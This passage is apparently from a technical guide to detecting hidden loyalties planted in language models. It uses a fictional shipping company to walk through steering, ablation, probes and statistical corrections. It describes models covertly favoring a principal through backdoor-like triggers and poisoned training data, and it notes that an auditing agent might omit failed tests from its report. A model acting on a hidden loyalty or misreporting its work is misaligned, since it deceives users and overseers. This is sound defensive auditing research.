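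A score near zero doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty. As Betley and colleagues point out, the absence of bias may mean that the model keeps its preferences out of its answers, or that it has no preference between these options. The requests may also lack the condition that activates the loyalty. A high score doesn't show what caused it, and with too few controls it may not even be specific to the candidate. The post *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes an entity swap on a model with a planted loyalty, in which the model recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for a control company and softer treatment for the target. With only one control, the model might have been harsh on that company rather than favorable to the target.

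### Finding directions tied to Brennick

The auditor now uses the 60 reserved requests. The auditor subtracts the average activation for the control versions from the average for the Brennick versions, then scales the result to length 1 to get a direction, v. Researchers call this direction the difference in means. They can compute it at every layer and token position and then pick the one that gives the strongest or clearest effect, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes.

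The auditor keeps the two sets of 60 prompts apart because picking the strongest effect and reporting it on the same prompts would exaggerate it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar design for a different behavior. The researchers split 100 test items in half, computed a unit-length direction from one half, and steered the model on the other. They intervened at layer 40, which left half the network to process the change. They also ran the steering code at zero strength to catch differences caused by the software alone.

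A direction can be a poor summary of the examples behind it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences from individual prompt pairs point the same way as their average. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If 100 pairs had nothing in common, the similarity of their differences to the average would typically be only about 0.1. An auditor who gets 0.1 for Brennick has averaged 100 unrelated differences, and steering with the result would reveal little about the company.

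SAE features are the alternative to a single averaged direction. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system called InterpAgent that finds and describes them with little human help. A user asks for features related to a concept, such as the Spanish language, and an agent named FeatureFinder works as follows:

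1. It takes a set of prompts with group labels, here requests that name Brennick and requests that name other carriers.
2. It records how active every feature is on every prompt, then rescales the values so that a few huge ones don't dominate.
3. It links each prompt to the prompts with the most similar activations and sorts the linked prompts into clusters.
4. For each feature, it orders the prompts by the feature's strength and tests whether one group sits unusually near the top, with a correction for the number of features tested.
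5. It drops features whose difference is statistically significant but small, ranks the rest, and returns the list with the prompts on which each feature is most active.

The first pass deliberately lets through many candidates, and a language model then keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. A second agent, FeatureExplainer, tests each proposed description by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. It revises the description when the feature does not respond as predicted. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a revised description scored higher than the first for 79% of 300 features.

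FeatureFinder needs labeled groups. It suits this test because the auditor chose the names and knows which prompt contains which, but it is a poor fit for a search without a candidate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested it on languages, computer code, mathematics and harmful content, but not on companies or loyalties. A feature that merely responds to the word "Brennick" would pass all of its filters.

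The auditor's choice of tokens and models to compare also matters. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* describes a search in a model that Anthropic had trained to hide a behavior. Forty-three features differed between answers that concealed the behavior and answers that confessed it, even after a strict correction for multiple tests. The difference appeared when the analysis covered only the model's own replies and disappeared when it covered whole conversations. Some of the features also reflected language patterns from the base model that training had amplified. For Brennick, the auditor should read the activations where the model decides, and check each feature in a version of the model from before the suspect stage of training.

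### Features that track favoritism without driving it

FeatureFinder chooses features by when they are active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that features chosen this way often don't change a model's output when someone intervenes on them. In one example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A standard ranking method selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large.

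Suppose a model has two features that are always equally strong, but only the second affects the answer. The first predicts the answer perfectly, so any ranking based on activity will place it at the top, yet increasing it alone doesn't change the answer. In Brennick's case, one feature might mark mentions of the company while another carries the preference. An auditor who ablated only the marker would see no change and might wrongly clear the model.

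Access to the weights offers a way out, because the auditor can compute a gradient: how much the output would change for a small move along each direction in the activations. The predicted effect of an intervention is then:

predicted change in score ≈ average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

If Brennick's score rises by 0.15 for each unit along v, adding four units should raise it by about 0.60. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, which runs through the layers in reverse.

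Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with ones based on activity alone, using four small models (GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B) and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, and the activity-based method 17% to 35%. The activity-based figure is below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their activity-based predictor read only the last token, and many of the features were active only on earlier ones. For features chosen by the strength of their association with the answer, the association also typically overstated the effect of a small steering push more than a hundredfold.

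They also prove that activity on ordinary text cannot, in general, settle the question. Two models could behave identically on all the text but respond in opposite ways to an intervention that pushes their activations in a direction the text never did. In their experiments, nearly all of the typical steering push lay outside the directions covered by the observed prompts. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time in a space with far more dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions, but an auditor would have no guarantee that they covered the right one.

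The proof applies to loyalties as much as to capitals, though the percentages may not carry over. The auditor can still use FeatureFinder to list features, then reorder the list by gradient before intervening. Guo and colleagues found that, in every combination of model and task, ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects than ablating sets chosen by rank tests like FeatureFinder's.

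### Steering and ablating Brennick's direction

With h for the activation and v for a direction of length 1, the two interventions are:

steering: h becomes h + αv

ablation: h becomes h − (h·v)v

The auditor chooses α, the size of the push, while h·v is the direction's existing strength. Suppose that when the model is about to answer, Brennick's direction has an average strength of 4.3 in requests that name Brennick, while each control's own direction has a strength of about 0.15 in requests that name that control. The results on the 60 test requests might look like this:

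| Intervention | Brennick's score | Controls' average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Add 4 units of the carrier's own direction | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Add 40 units of the carrier's own direction | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Ablate the carrier's own direction | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Move 4.3 units in a random direction (average of 20) | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

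Adding four units along the Brennick direction raises Brennick's score by 0.60, as predicted from the gradient. The controls gain 0.56 from a push along their own directions. Any carrier the model can represent gets more recommendations when the auditor strengthens its representation, so this result is no evidence of loyalty. Reporting only that a "Brennick feature" makes the model recommend Brennick would be misleading.

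At 40 units, every carrier wins with an implausible probability of about 95%, and Brennick's lead almost disappears. If the activation has a length of 50, the push is nearly as long as the activation. Guo and colleagues tested the gradient's predictions by scaling the push to the highest strength each feature reached in ordinary text. At that strength, the predicted sign was right for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the predicted effect was off by more than half its size for most features.

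A forced choice can hide the damage, because the model assigns probabilities to A and B even when it can no longer write a sensible sentence. At each dose, the auditor should also read some free text and ask a few unrelated questions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran a similar check when they steered a small Gemma model with a multiplier of −50 along a direction related to explosives. The model's refusal weakened on the targeted prompt, but it still followed harmless instructions and refused an unrelated illicit request. They show this on only a handful of prompts, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the check than as evidence for the direction.

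Ablation is more informative in this example. Brennick's score falls from 0.85 to 0.20 while the controls barely move, so the gap between them shrinks by about five-sixths. Pushing any carrier's direction has roughly the same effect per unit, but only Brennick's direction is already strong when the model decides. The model's preference for Brennick in these requests therefore works largely through that direction.

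Ablation may instead have stopped the model from recognizing the name, so that it treats Brennick as an unknown carrier and shows no preference of any kind. To check, the auditor can ask the ablated model where Brennick is based and what it ships. If the model still answers correctly, the direction carries something more specific than the company's identity. If ablation had changed nothing, the model might still favor Brennick, because the preference could run through other directions or enter at a later layer.

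Random directions show whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Most have little effect. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, tested rotation within planes made from two random directions. Five of six models showed little or no change, and the sixth, a small Qwen model, behaved erratically. One random direction is therefore not enough, and 20 give the auditor a range of effects.

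In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 50 has a component of only about 50 ÷ √4096 = 0.8 along a typical random direction. Ablating that component would change the activation far less than removing Brennick's 4.3 units, so Brennick's direction would look special just because its edit was larger. The control in the last row of the table avoids this by moving the activation the full 4.3 units in each random direction.

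Even a well-made direction can steer the model toward the opposite of the intended behavior. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that standard difference-in-means vectors did this at most layers on three of four tasks. If adding v lowers Brennick's score, the auditor should try −v and other layers before concluding anything, and should use the reserved requests to choose the sign and layer.

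Running the whole table takes little compute. Sixty requests in two letter orders with 20 names make 2,400 forward passes per setting, and the table has 24 settings, counting each random direction separately. At 200 tokens a request, that comes to about 11.5 million tokens. Writing fair requests and choosing good controls take longer.

### Knowing, liking, praise and loyalty

A model might favor Brennick because it is loyal to the company, but three innocent explanations can produce some of the same results. The model may know a lot about Brennick, it may have read a lot of praise for Brennick, or it may like Brennick without doing anything for its benefit. The table shows the most likely pattern under each explanation.

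| Explanation | Equal offers | Facts clearly favor the rival | Brennick stands to gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Brennick well | Scores near equally famous controls | Picks the rival | No change |
| Has read much praise of it | Favors Brennick, as other developers' models do | Mostly picks the rival | No change |
| Likes it | Favors Brennick | Still leans toward Brennick | No change |
| Acts for its sake | Favors Brennick | Still leans toward Brennick | Favors it more |

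Knowledge of the candidate is the easiest thing to separate from loyalty. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) kept the topic of a text fixed and switched the news from good to bad. The model's internal responses switched sign, which ruled out a response to the topic alone. An auditor could do the same with pairs such as "Brennick won a safety award" and "Brennick paid a safety fine." A direction that only registers the company responds to both in the same way, while one that tracks Brennick's fortunes responds in opposite ways. The auditor should check several layers, because Venkatesh's models processed bad news in early layers and good news in middle to late ones. A model can track a company's fortunes without being loyal to it, so the auditor should run the same test on the controls.

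To test whether public praise explains the model's preference for Brennick, the auditor needs requests in which Brennick's quality is bad or irrelevant. If the request states that Brennick delivers late and charges 10% more, a model that relied on reputation should mostly switch to the rival. The auditor can also ask whether an employee should report a customs violation by Brennick, since a good reputation for punctuality shouldn't affect the answer. Other developers' models were probably trained on much of the same public praise, so the comparison gap of 0.20 is a fair first estimate of the praise's effect. But an attacker can plant favorable articles in the training data, in which case the praise caused the loyalty.

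The hardest distinction is between liking Brennick and acting for its sake. The July 2026 hackathon repository *LoyalLens* by 2vane has a direct test for it, which fits a line through the scores from many decisions. With letters changed to avoid confusion with the steering strength α:

score = a + b·m + g·c

Here m is how much the principal stands to gain, and c is presumably the cost of the choice to somebody else. The constant a measures how much the model likes the principal when the principal has nothing at stake. The slope b measures how strongly the principal's gain counts as a reason for the model to act.

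Suppose the auditor varies Brennick's gain from 0 to 3 and keeps the cost fixed at zero. One model scores 0.8 every time, so a = 0.8 and b = 0. Another scores 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Both average 0.8, so an ordinary entity swap would not distinguish them. The second model is more worrying because its favoritism grows with Brennick's gain.

The slope can also mislead. In the earlier example, the loyalty to Brennick activates only on large contracts, which usually bring Brennick more profit. A model with a "large contract" trigger would therefore show a positive slope even if it didn't weigh Brennick's interests. To tell whether the model responds to contract size or to Brennick's profit, the auditor can describe a large contract on which Brennick breaks even. Fitting the same line for the controls also makes sense, since a model might help any company more when that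 company has more at stake.

A model may act on somebody's behalf through how hard it works on a task, as well as through its answers. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. An auditor could check whether a model takes more steps to fix a failed booking with Brennick than one with a rival.

### LoyalLens and its perfect score

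2vane reports that the planted loyalties behaved as liking, meaning the models favored the principal but did not treat its gain as a reason to act. An auditor who defined loyalty by the slope alone would therefore have cleared models that were deliberately trained to be loyal. This could be a quirk of small models trained on simple examples, but it is a reason to take a large constant seriously even when the slope is flat.

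2vane trained a loyal model and a control model on data that differed only in about 120 answer tokens, which favored a fictional principal in the loyal version and were neutral in the control. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, told the two models apart with an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen loyal example higher than a randomly chosen control example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect separation. The probe still separated the models on prompts that never mentioned the principal. If the result holds up, it suggests that a loyalty can leave a trace in a model's activations even when it isn't affecting the output.

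A probe may be able to separate any two separately trained models, whatever they learned. 2vane addresses this by arguing that the training sets are so similar that only the loyalty can explain the difference, which is reasonable for this pair. Chance differences between training runs are still worth checking, since bookxd found that one training run in three showed a statistically significant effect where the true effect was zero. Several control models from separate runs would show how easily the probe separates two models with no hidden loyalty.

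An auditor of a real model rarely has a control like this. A developer might have a version from before the suspect training stage, but the two versions would differ by millions of training tokens, most of them about coding, tone or safety. A probe could separate the versions perfectly using those differences, without detecting any loyalty to Brennick. Building a true control would mean repeating the training without the examples that taught the loyalty, and an auditor who could identify those examples would already have found it.

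As 2vane acknowledges, the direction also fails to transfer between principals, so a probe trained on loyalty to one company does not detect loyalty to another. An auditor therefore can't train a probe on planted loyalties and use it to check a list of 200 names. xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* provides a broader set of models for testing transfer, with ten small loyal models and a matched control for each. Their loyalties are to nation-states, corporations, an AI executive, a political leader and ideologies. The card describes the models and points to a companion repository for the transfer results.

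The models in LoyalLens are small, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights, and the project withholds the recipe for planting the loyalties from its repository, so outsiders can't easily rebuild them. The README gives neither the number of test prompts nor the fitted values of the constant and slope. The perfect score is best treated as a promising claim until somebody checks it against the project's full report and replicates it. The README also compares that score with the 0% detection rate that Lamerton and Roger got without knowing the principal. The comparison favors the white-box method, because their auditors had to get the model to admit the loyalty or act on it, while the probe only had to distinguish between two known models.

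## Avoiding false discoveries across many candidates and features

Testing Brennick against 19 controls is a small experiment. An auditor who compares each of 200 candidates with its controls on 100 internal features runs 200 × 100 = 20,000 tests, and some of them will look like evidence of a loyalty by chance.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the explanation the auditor hopes to rule out. When it is true, the p-value falls below 0.01 one time in a hundred. If the model has no loyalty and the auditor runs 20,000 tests, flagging each one with p below 0.01, the expected number of false hits is 20,000 × 0.01 = 200, an average of one per candidate.

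In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because they tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tests many directions in the activations for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion. Some directions reach p below 0.05, although the network has had no training.

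### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% across 20,000 tests, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 20,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

A permutation test can produce such p-values without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. Suppose each of 60 requests exists in two versions, one naming Brennick and one naming a control. The auditor measures how much more active a feature is in the Brennick versions, then swaps the two labels at random within each request and measures again. After B rounds of shuffling:

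p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) ÷ (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 ÷ (B + 1). Twenty shuffles are enough to get below 0.05, but reaching 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 400,000. All 20,000 tests together need 8 billion shuffles, but this takes little compute because each shuffle only adds up 60 stored numbers and the model doesn't have to run again. Getting enough data is harder, because the difference has to be about 4.6 standard errors from zero to reach the Bonferroni threshold, compared with 2.3 for p below 0.01.

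Holm's version of the correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies it to 24,576 SAE features in GPT-2 Small to look for features linked to the model's mistakes. The paper uses Holm rather than more permissive methods because a person reads every significant feature. An auditor looking for loyalties has the same reason to be strict, and each false hit also casts suspicion on a real person or company.

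### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of (k ÷ m) × q, where q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.
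3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

Here are ten made-up p-values with q = 0.05:

| Rank k | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by Benjamini-Hochberg | Flagged by Bonferroni (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
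| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.140 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.410 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.050 | No | No |

The third test's p-value is above its limit, but the procedure still flags that test because the fourth p-value is within its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg finds four results and Bonferroni finds two. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together, but features inside a model can also move in opposite directions. A stricter version covers every case, with limits about ten times smaller for 20,000 tests.

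Benjamini-Hochberg finds more than Bonferroni only when several p-values are small at once. Its limit for the smallest p-value is q ÷ m, the same as the Bonferroni threshold, and the limit rises with each rank. Suppose q is 0.05 and only one of 20,000 tests is a true positive, with a p-value of 10⁻⁵. It would pass if it ranked fourth, where the limit is 4 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵, but that requires three other tests to have smaller p-values by chance. On average, only 0.2 of the other tests will fall below 10⁻⁵, and the probability that three or more do is about one in 900. A secret loyalty to one principal is close to this situation, so Benjamini-Hochberg gives the auditor almost no advantage over Bonferroni.

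The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure helps more if the loyalty shows up in many of the principal's features. If ten Brennick features each have a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵, all ten pass because the limit for rank 10 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, while none passes Bonferroni. But the procedure controls the false discovery rate among features, and the auditor needs to decide which candidates to accuse. Suppose it flags 95 features belonging to the true principal and one belonging to each of five innocent candidates. Only 5% of the flagged features are false, but five of the six candidates under suspicion are innocent.

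### One statistic per candidate

Both problems shrink if the auditor combines each candidate's 100 features into a single statistic. This leaves 200 tests, one per candidate, and raises the Bonferroni threshold 100-fold to 0.05 ÷ 200 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. A permutation test can reach that threshold with about 4,000 shuffles. Each shuffle swaps the names in whole requests, which keeps the 100 features together, so the test accounts for any correlation between them.

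The best way to combine the features depends on whether the auditor expects a loyalty to affect many of them or only a few. If the loyalty raises each of 100 independent features by half a standard error, no single test will detect it, but their sum is 0.5 × √100 = 5 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the loyalty raises only one feature, by five standard errors, the sum is just half a standard error above zero, and taking the largest of the 100 values works better. However, the largest value has 100 chances to be high by luck, so using it requires nearly all of the original correction. Trying both methods and reporting the better result counts as two tests. The entity-swap score avoids this choice because it measures the model's decisions with one number per candidate.

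The looser threshold also requires fewer replies. Suppose a model shows the loyal behavior in 18% of replies about its principal and 6% of replies about anyone else, roughly the rates Lamerton and Roger found in their name-swap test. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the auditor needs about 265 replies per name at a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and about 415 at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With the 50 replies per name that Lamerton and Roger had, comparing the true principal with each of the four other politicians gives p-values between about 0.03 and 0.12, so their result, though real, would not have been significant in a sweep of 200 candidates.

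### Why "no difference" is the wrong null hypothesis

Even if all these corrections work perfectly, the search can still flag dozens of candidates that the model doesn't favor. The permutation test above swaps names within requests, so its null hypothesis is that the two names are interchangeable. This is never quite true for a language model, because two names are different strings of text and even an untrained network computes different activations for them. Training also exposes the model to different text about each company.

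With enough data, any such difference becomes significant. Suppose a model picks a carrier 50.5% of the time instead of the correct 50%, which is a score of 0.02, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across requests. After about 7,600 requests, the standard error is 0.0057, and this trivial preference reaches the significance threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Suppose the model's ordinary attitudes toward 200 innocent carriers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 7,600 requests for each carrier, about 87 of the 200 would test as significantly favored. The most favored would typically score about 0.33 above the average, which might alarm an auditor who didn't know how much the model's attitudes ordinarily vary.

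*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of false finding. Correcting for multiple tests removes the first kind. In the second, which is harder to rule out, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomized network. The paper recommends testing against explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels or a partly trained version of the model. These are useful checks on the method, but a random network is a weak comparison for loyalty. It has not been trained on any text about Brennick, so finding a stronger preference in the real model only shows that the preference came from training, which would also be true if the model had just learned that Brennick has a good reputation.

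### Using the controls as the null

The null hypothesis should instead be that the model treats Brennick as it ordinarily treats similar companies, so that Brennick is one more draw from the population its controls come from. The auditor estimates that population from the controls' own scores, and statisticians call the result an empirical null:

t = (candidate's score − controls' average) ÷ (s × √(1 + 1/m))

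Here s is the standard deviation of the controls' scores and m is now the number of controls. The 1/m allows for uncertainty about their average. In the earlier example, Brennick scored 0.85 and the 19 controls averaged 0.09. If s is 0.12, t is about 6.2 and the p-value is around 4 × 10⁻⁶. More requests reduce the random error in each score but not the ordinary variation between companies, so a lot of data alone no longer makes a trivial preference significant.

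This p-value assumes that control scores follow a bell curve far beyond any score the auditor has seen. Replacing one average control with a well-liked carrier that scores 0.60 raises the p-value about sixtyfold, to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, just under the 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ threshold. Ranking Brennick against the controls avoids this assumption, but with 19 controls it can't give a p-value below 1 in 20. To reach the threshold by ranking, the auditor would need 3,999 controls, and there may not be that many comparable shipping companies.

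As a compromise, the auditor can pool controls across candidates. If each of the 200 candidates has 20 controls of its own, the auditor can treat each control in turn as the suspect, compute its t from the rest of its group, and collect 4,000 values from innocent entities. A candidate whose t exceeds all 4,000 has a p-value of 1 in 4,001, which just meets the threshold. The sweep covers 4,200 names with 120 forward passes each, or about 100 million tokens at 200 tokens per request. At the $5 per million assumed earlier, that costs about $500. The method assumes that t is distributed similarly for shipping companies, politicians and engineers, which the auditor can check by comparing the groups.

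Badly matched controls can produce false positives or false negatives. Suppose the model has no hidden loyalty to Brennick, a famous carrier that scores 0.30 because of its publicity. Against 19 obscure regional carriers that average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, t is about 5.8 and Brennick appears to be a favored principal. Against equally famous carriers that average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.12, t is 0.8 and Brennick looks ordinary. A mixed group of airlines, charities and shipping companies makes a false negative likely, because its scores vary so much that a loyal model's favoritism fits within the spread. Controls that resemble the true principal too closely can also hide a loyalty.

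The judge can also distort the comparison. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of their language-model judge's verdicts by hand and found five errors, all false alarms. Three came from ten conversations where the judge had flagged the model as acting for a politician other than its principal. If that error rate is typical, they estimate, their less selective model acted for the wrong politician in about 13 of 100 conversations, rather than the judge's count of 19. An auditor who hand-checks only the positives for the candidate will leave the controls' rate too high and underestimate how specific the loyalty is.

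### Knockoffs

Knockoffs do for features what control entities do for candidates. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this established statistical method to SAE features, using sentiment in film reviews as the test case. The idea is to give every feature a synthetic twin. The twins have the same correlations with one another and with the original features, but no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. The procedure has four steps:

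1. Generate a twin for each feature.
2. Fit a model that predicts the label from all the features and all the twins, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its twin|.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

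An irrelevant feature and its twin are equally likely to get the larger weight, so the feature's W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative W values therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have strongly positive ones.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and an SAE with 32,768 features at one layer. He ran 4,096 labeled sentences through them and kept the 512 features with the highest average activity. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512. The threshold was 0.158, so the formula in step 4 implies that at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or lower.

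He concludes that about 25% of these features carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 75% claim is too strong, because a relevant feature can fail a strict test. He also interprets the most negative features as misleading patterns, although irrelevant features should produce negative values about half the time. The guarantee is only approximate here, because he generated the twins as though activations followed a bell curve, but SAE features are zero on most text. One of the ten strongest was active on only 5% of the sentences. He measured the reported 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences he used to fit the model. He also ran the procedure with a single random seed, so another set of twins might select somewhat different features.

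The method has two further problems for an auditor looking for a loyalty. First, the fit needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar reduced 32,768 features to 512, and he acknowledges that this may discard rare but important ones. A feature that responds only to large undecided freight contracts would almost certainly be discarded. Second, the threshold formula can't return a short list. With q = 0.1 and no negative values, the ratio is 1 ÷ (number selected), so the procedure selects at least ten features or none. If an auditor ran it on 200 candidates, one of them the principal, it would most likely select no one.

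Knockoffs also select features by association. Guo and colleagues, who cite Enkhbayar, point out that controlling selection errors does not establish whether intervening on a selected feature would change the output. The features they found to be poor targets for ablation had passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If the loyalty appears often enough in the text, an auditor could use knockoffs to shorten a list of features and then ablate the remaining ones one at a time.

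### Searches that choose the next test as they go

So far the number of tests has been known, but an investigator agent chooses its tests as it goes. It might ask about freight, notice that the model mentions Brennick twice, try refrigerated cargo, switch to large contracts, and report the most striking result. If it runs 340 tests, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 ÷ 340 would still be too lenient, because the agent would have run other tests if the early results had been different, and the most striking result could have come from any of them.

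Deciding when to stop based on the results so far also raises the risk of a false discovery. An auditor who checks a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. An auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to get one (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

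The most dependable remedy is to confirm the finding on fresh data. The agent can explore one set of requests freely, then submit a short list of claims. Before looking at the second set, the auditor fixes every detail of each claim, including the direction, layer, dose, activation condition and score. With five claims, the significance threshold on the second set is 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, no matter how many tests the agent ran on the first. Guo and colleagues split their data this way, choosing features with 7,063 prompts and measuring interventions on 1,755 others.

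The second set can be used only once. If a claim fails and the agent adjusts it, the adjusted claim needs new requests. The auditor should also use new controls, since the agent may have settled on Brennick partly because the first controls happened to score low. The confirmation test has to use the empirical null too, because fresh data can't remove an ordinary preference. The most favored of 200 innocent carriers will still score well above average on new requests because the model really does favor it.

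A complete log makes the confirmation credible. For each test, it should record the claim, the prompts, the model version, the score and the result. The testing software should write the log automatically, because the agent might leave failed tests out of its summary. A log also lets somebody run the same agent, with the same instructions and budget, on models known to have no loyalty. If the agent reports a loyalty in eight of 20 clean models, its report on the suspect model means little. Lamerton and Roger ran a similar check on their five static methods. None of the 2,250 replies from their three untrained models counted as a loyalty after hand-checking, although those methods began with prompts written in advance.

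### Tests that are valid whenever the auditor stops

Some tests stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. They use an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that rejecting the null when the e-value reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null. If the null is true, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

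Suppose the controls suggest that the model might pick an innocent carrier over the rival up to 60% of the time, and the auditor suspects it picks Brennick 70% of the time. After each new request, the auditor multiplies the e-value by 0.7 ÷ 0.6 = 1.17 if the model picks Brennick, and by 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 if it picks the rival. At a true rate of 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1, so the e-value doesn't grow on average. At a true rate of 70%, it typically reaches 20 after about 140 requests. For a sweep of 200 candidates, the target is 1 ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁴) = 4,000, which typically takes about 385 requests. The auditor can stop as soon as the e-value reaches the target, or continue if it hasn't. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a test that multiplies likelihood ratios like this is equivalent to statistician Abraham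 Wald's sequential test without its rule for stopping early in favor of the null hypothesis.

E-values are also easy to combine. The product of independent e-values is an e-value, so results of 50 on one set of requests and 90 on another give 4,500, enough for the sweep. The average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they're correlated, so the auditor can also combine a candidate's 100 features by averaging their e-values.

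Zhou and colleagues extend the betting approach to an auditor who chooses each test after seeing the result of the last. Their null hypothesis is that the system performs acceptably on every group containing at least a given share of the inputs (5% in their experiments). The auditor can bet against a different group each time, but every bet draws on the same pool of money. The number of groups tried no longer matters, because each bad guess loses some of that money. This protection disappears if an agent refills the pool after losing, or keeps ten pools and reports the fullest. One of their variants divides the starting money among possible starting times, so that early exploration doesn't use it all up.

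In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the model was weak needed only 15 to 25 answers to demonstrate a failure. A second test used a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy on individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without knowing them in advance, and found the failure with fewer notes than fixed sampling plans. These failures were large and fairly common. A test whose null hypothesis is a failure rate of 5% or less would miss a loyalty that activates on one request in 1,000, unless the auditor writes requests that meet its condition more often.

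Steering and ablation need the same protection, because auditors often watch those results arrive and stop when they look clear. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for the average effect of an intervention that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously. For effects scaled between 0 and 1, the simplest version gives a margin of:

√(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

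Here n is the number of interventions so far and δ is the acceptable chance that the interval ever misses the true value. The formula divides δ among all possible sample sizes. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.095. If the auditor had fixed n in advance, an ordinary interval of the same type would have a margin of 0.043, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the margin.

A method based on betting gives a narrower interval when the results vary little. Asiaee tested it and the simple method on groups of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 Small. One group of 13 heads restored about 97% of the model's normal behavior on a simple grammatical task. The simple method needed 1,875 trials to certify that the group restored at least 90%, and the betting method needed 102. Asiaee also simulated an evaluator on a small image-recognition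 network who checked the interval every ten samples and stopped the first time it excluded a chosen value. Across 500 runs per setting, coverage stayed at or above the stated level.

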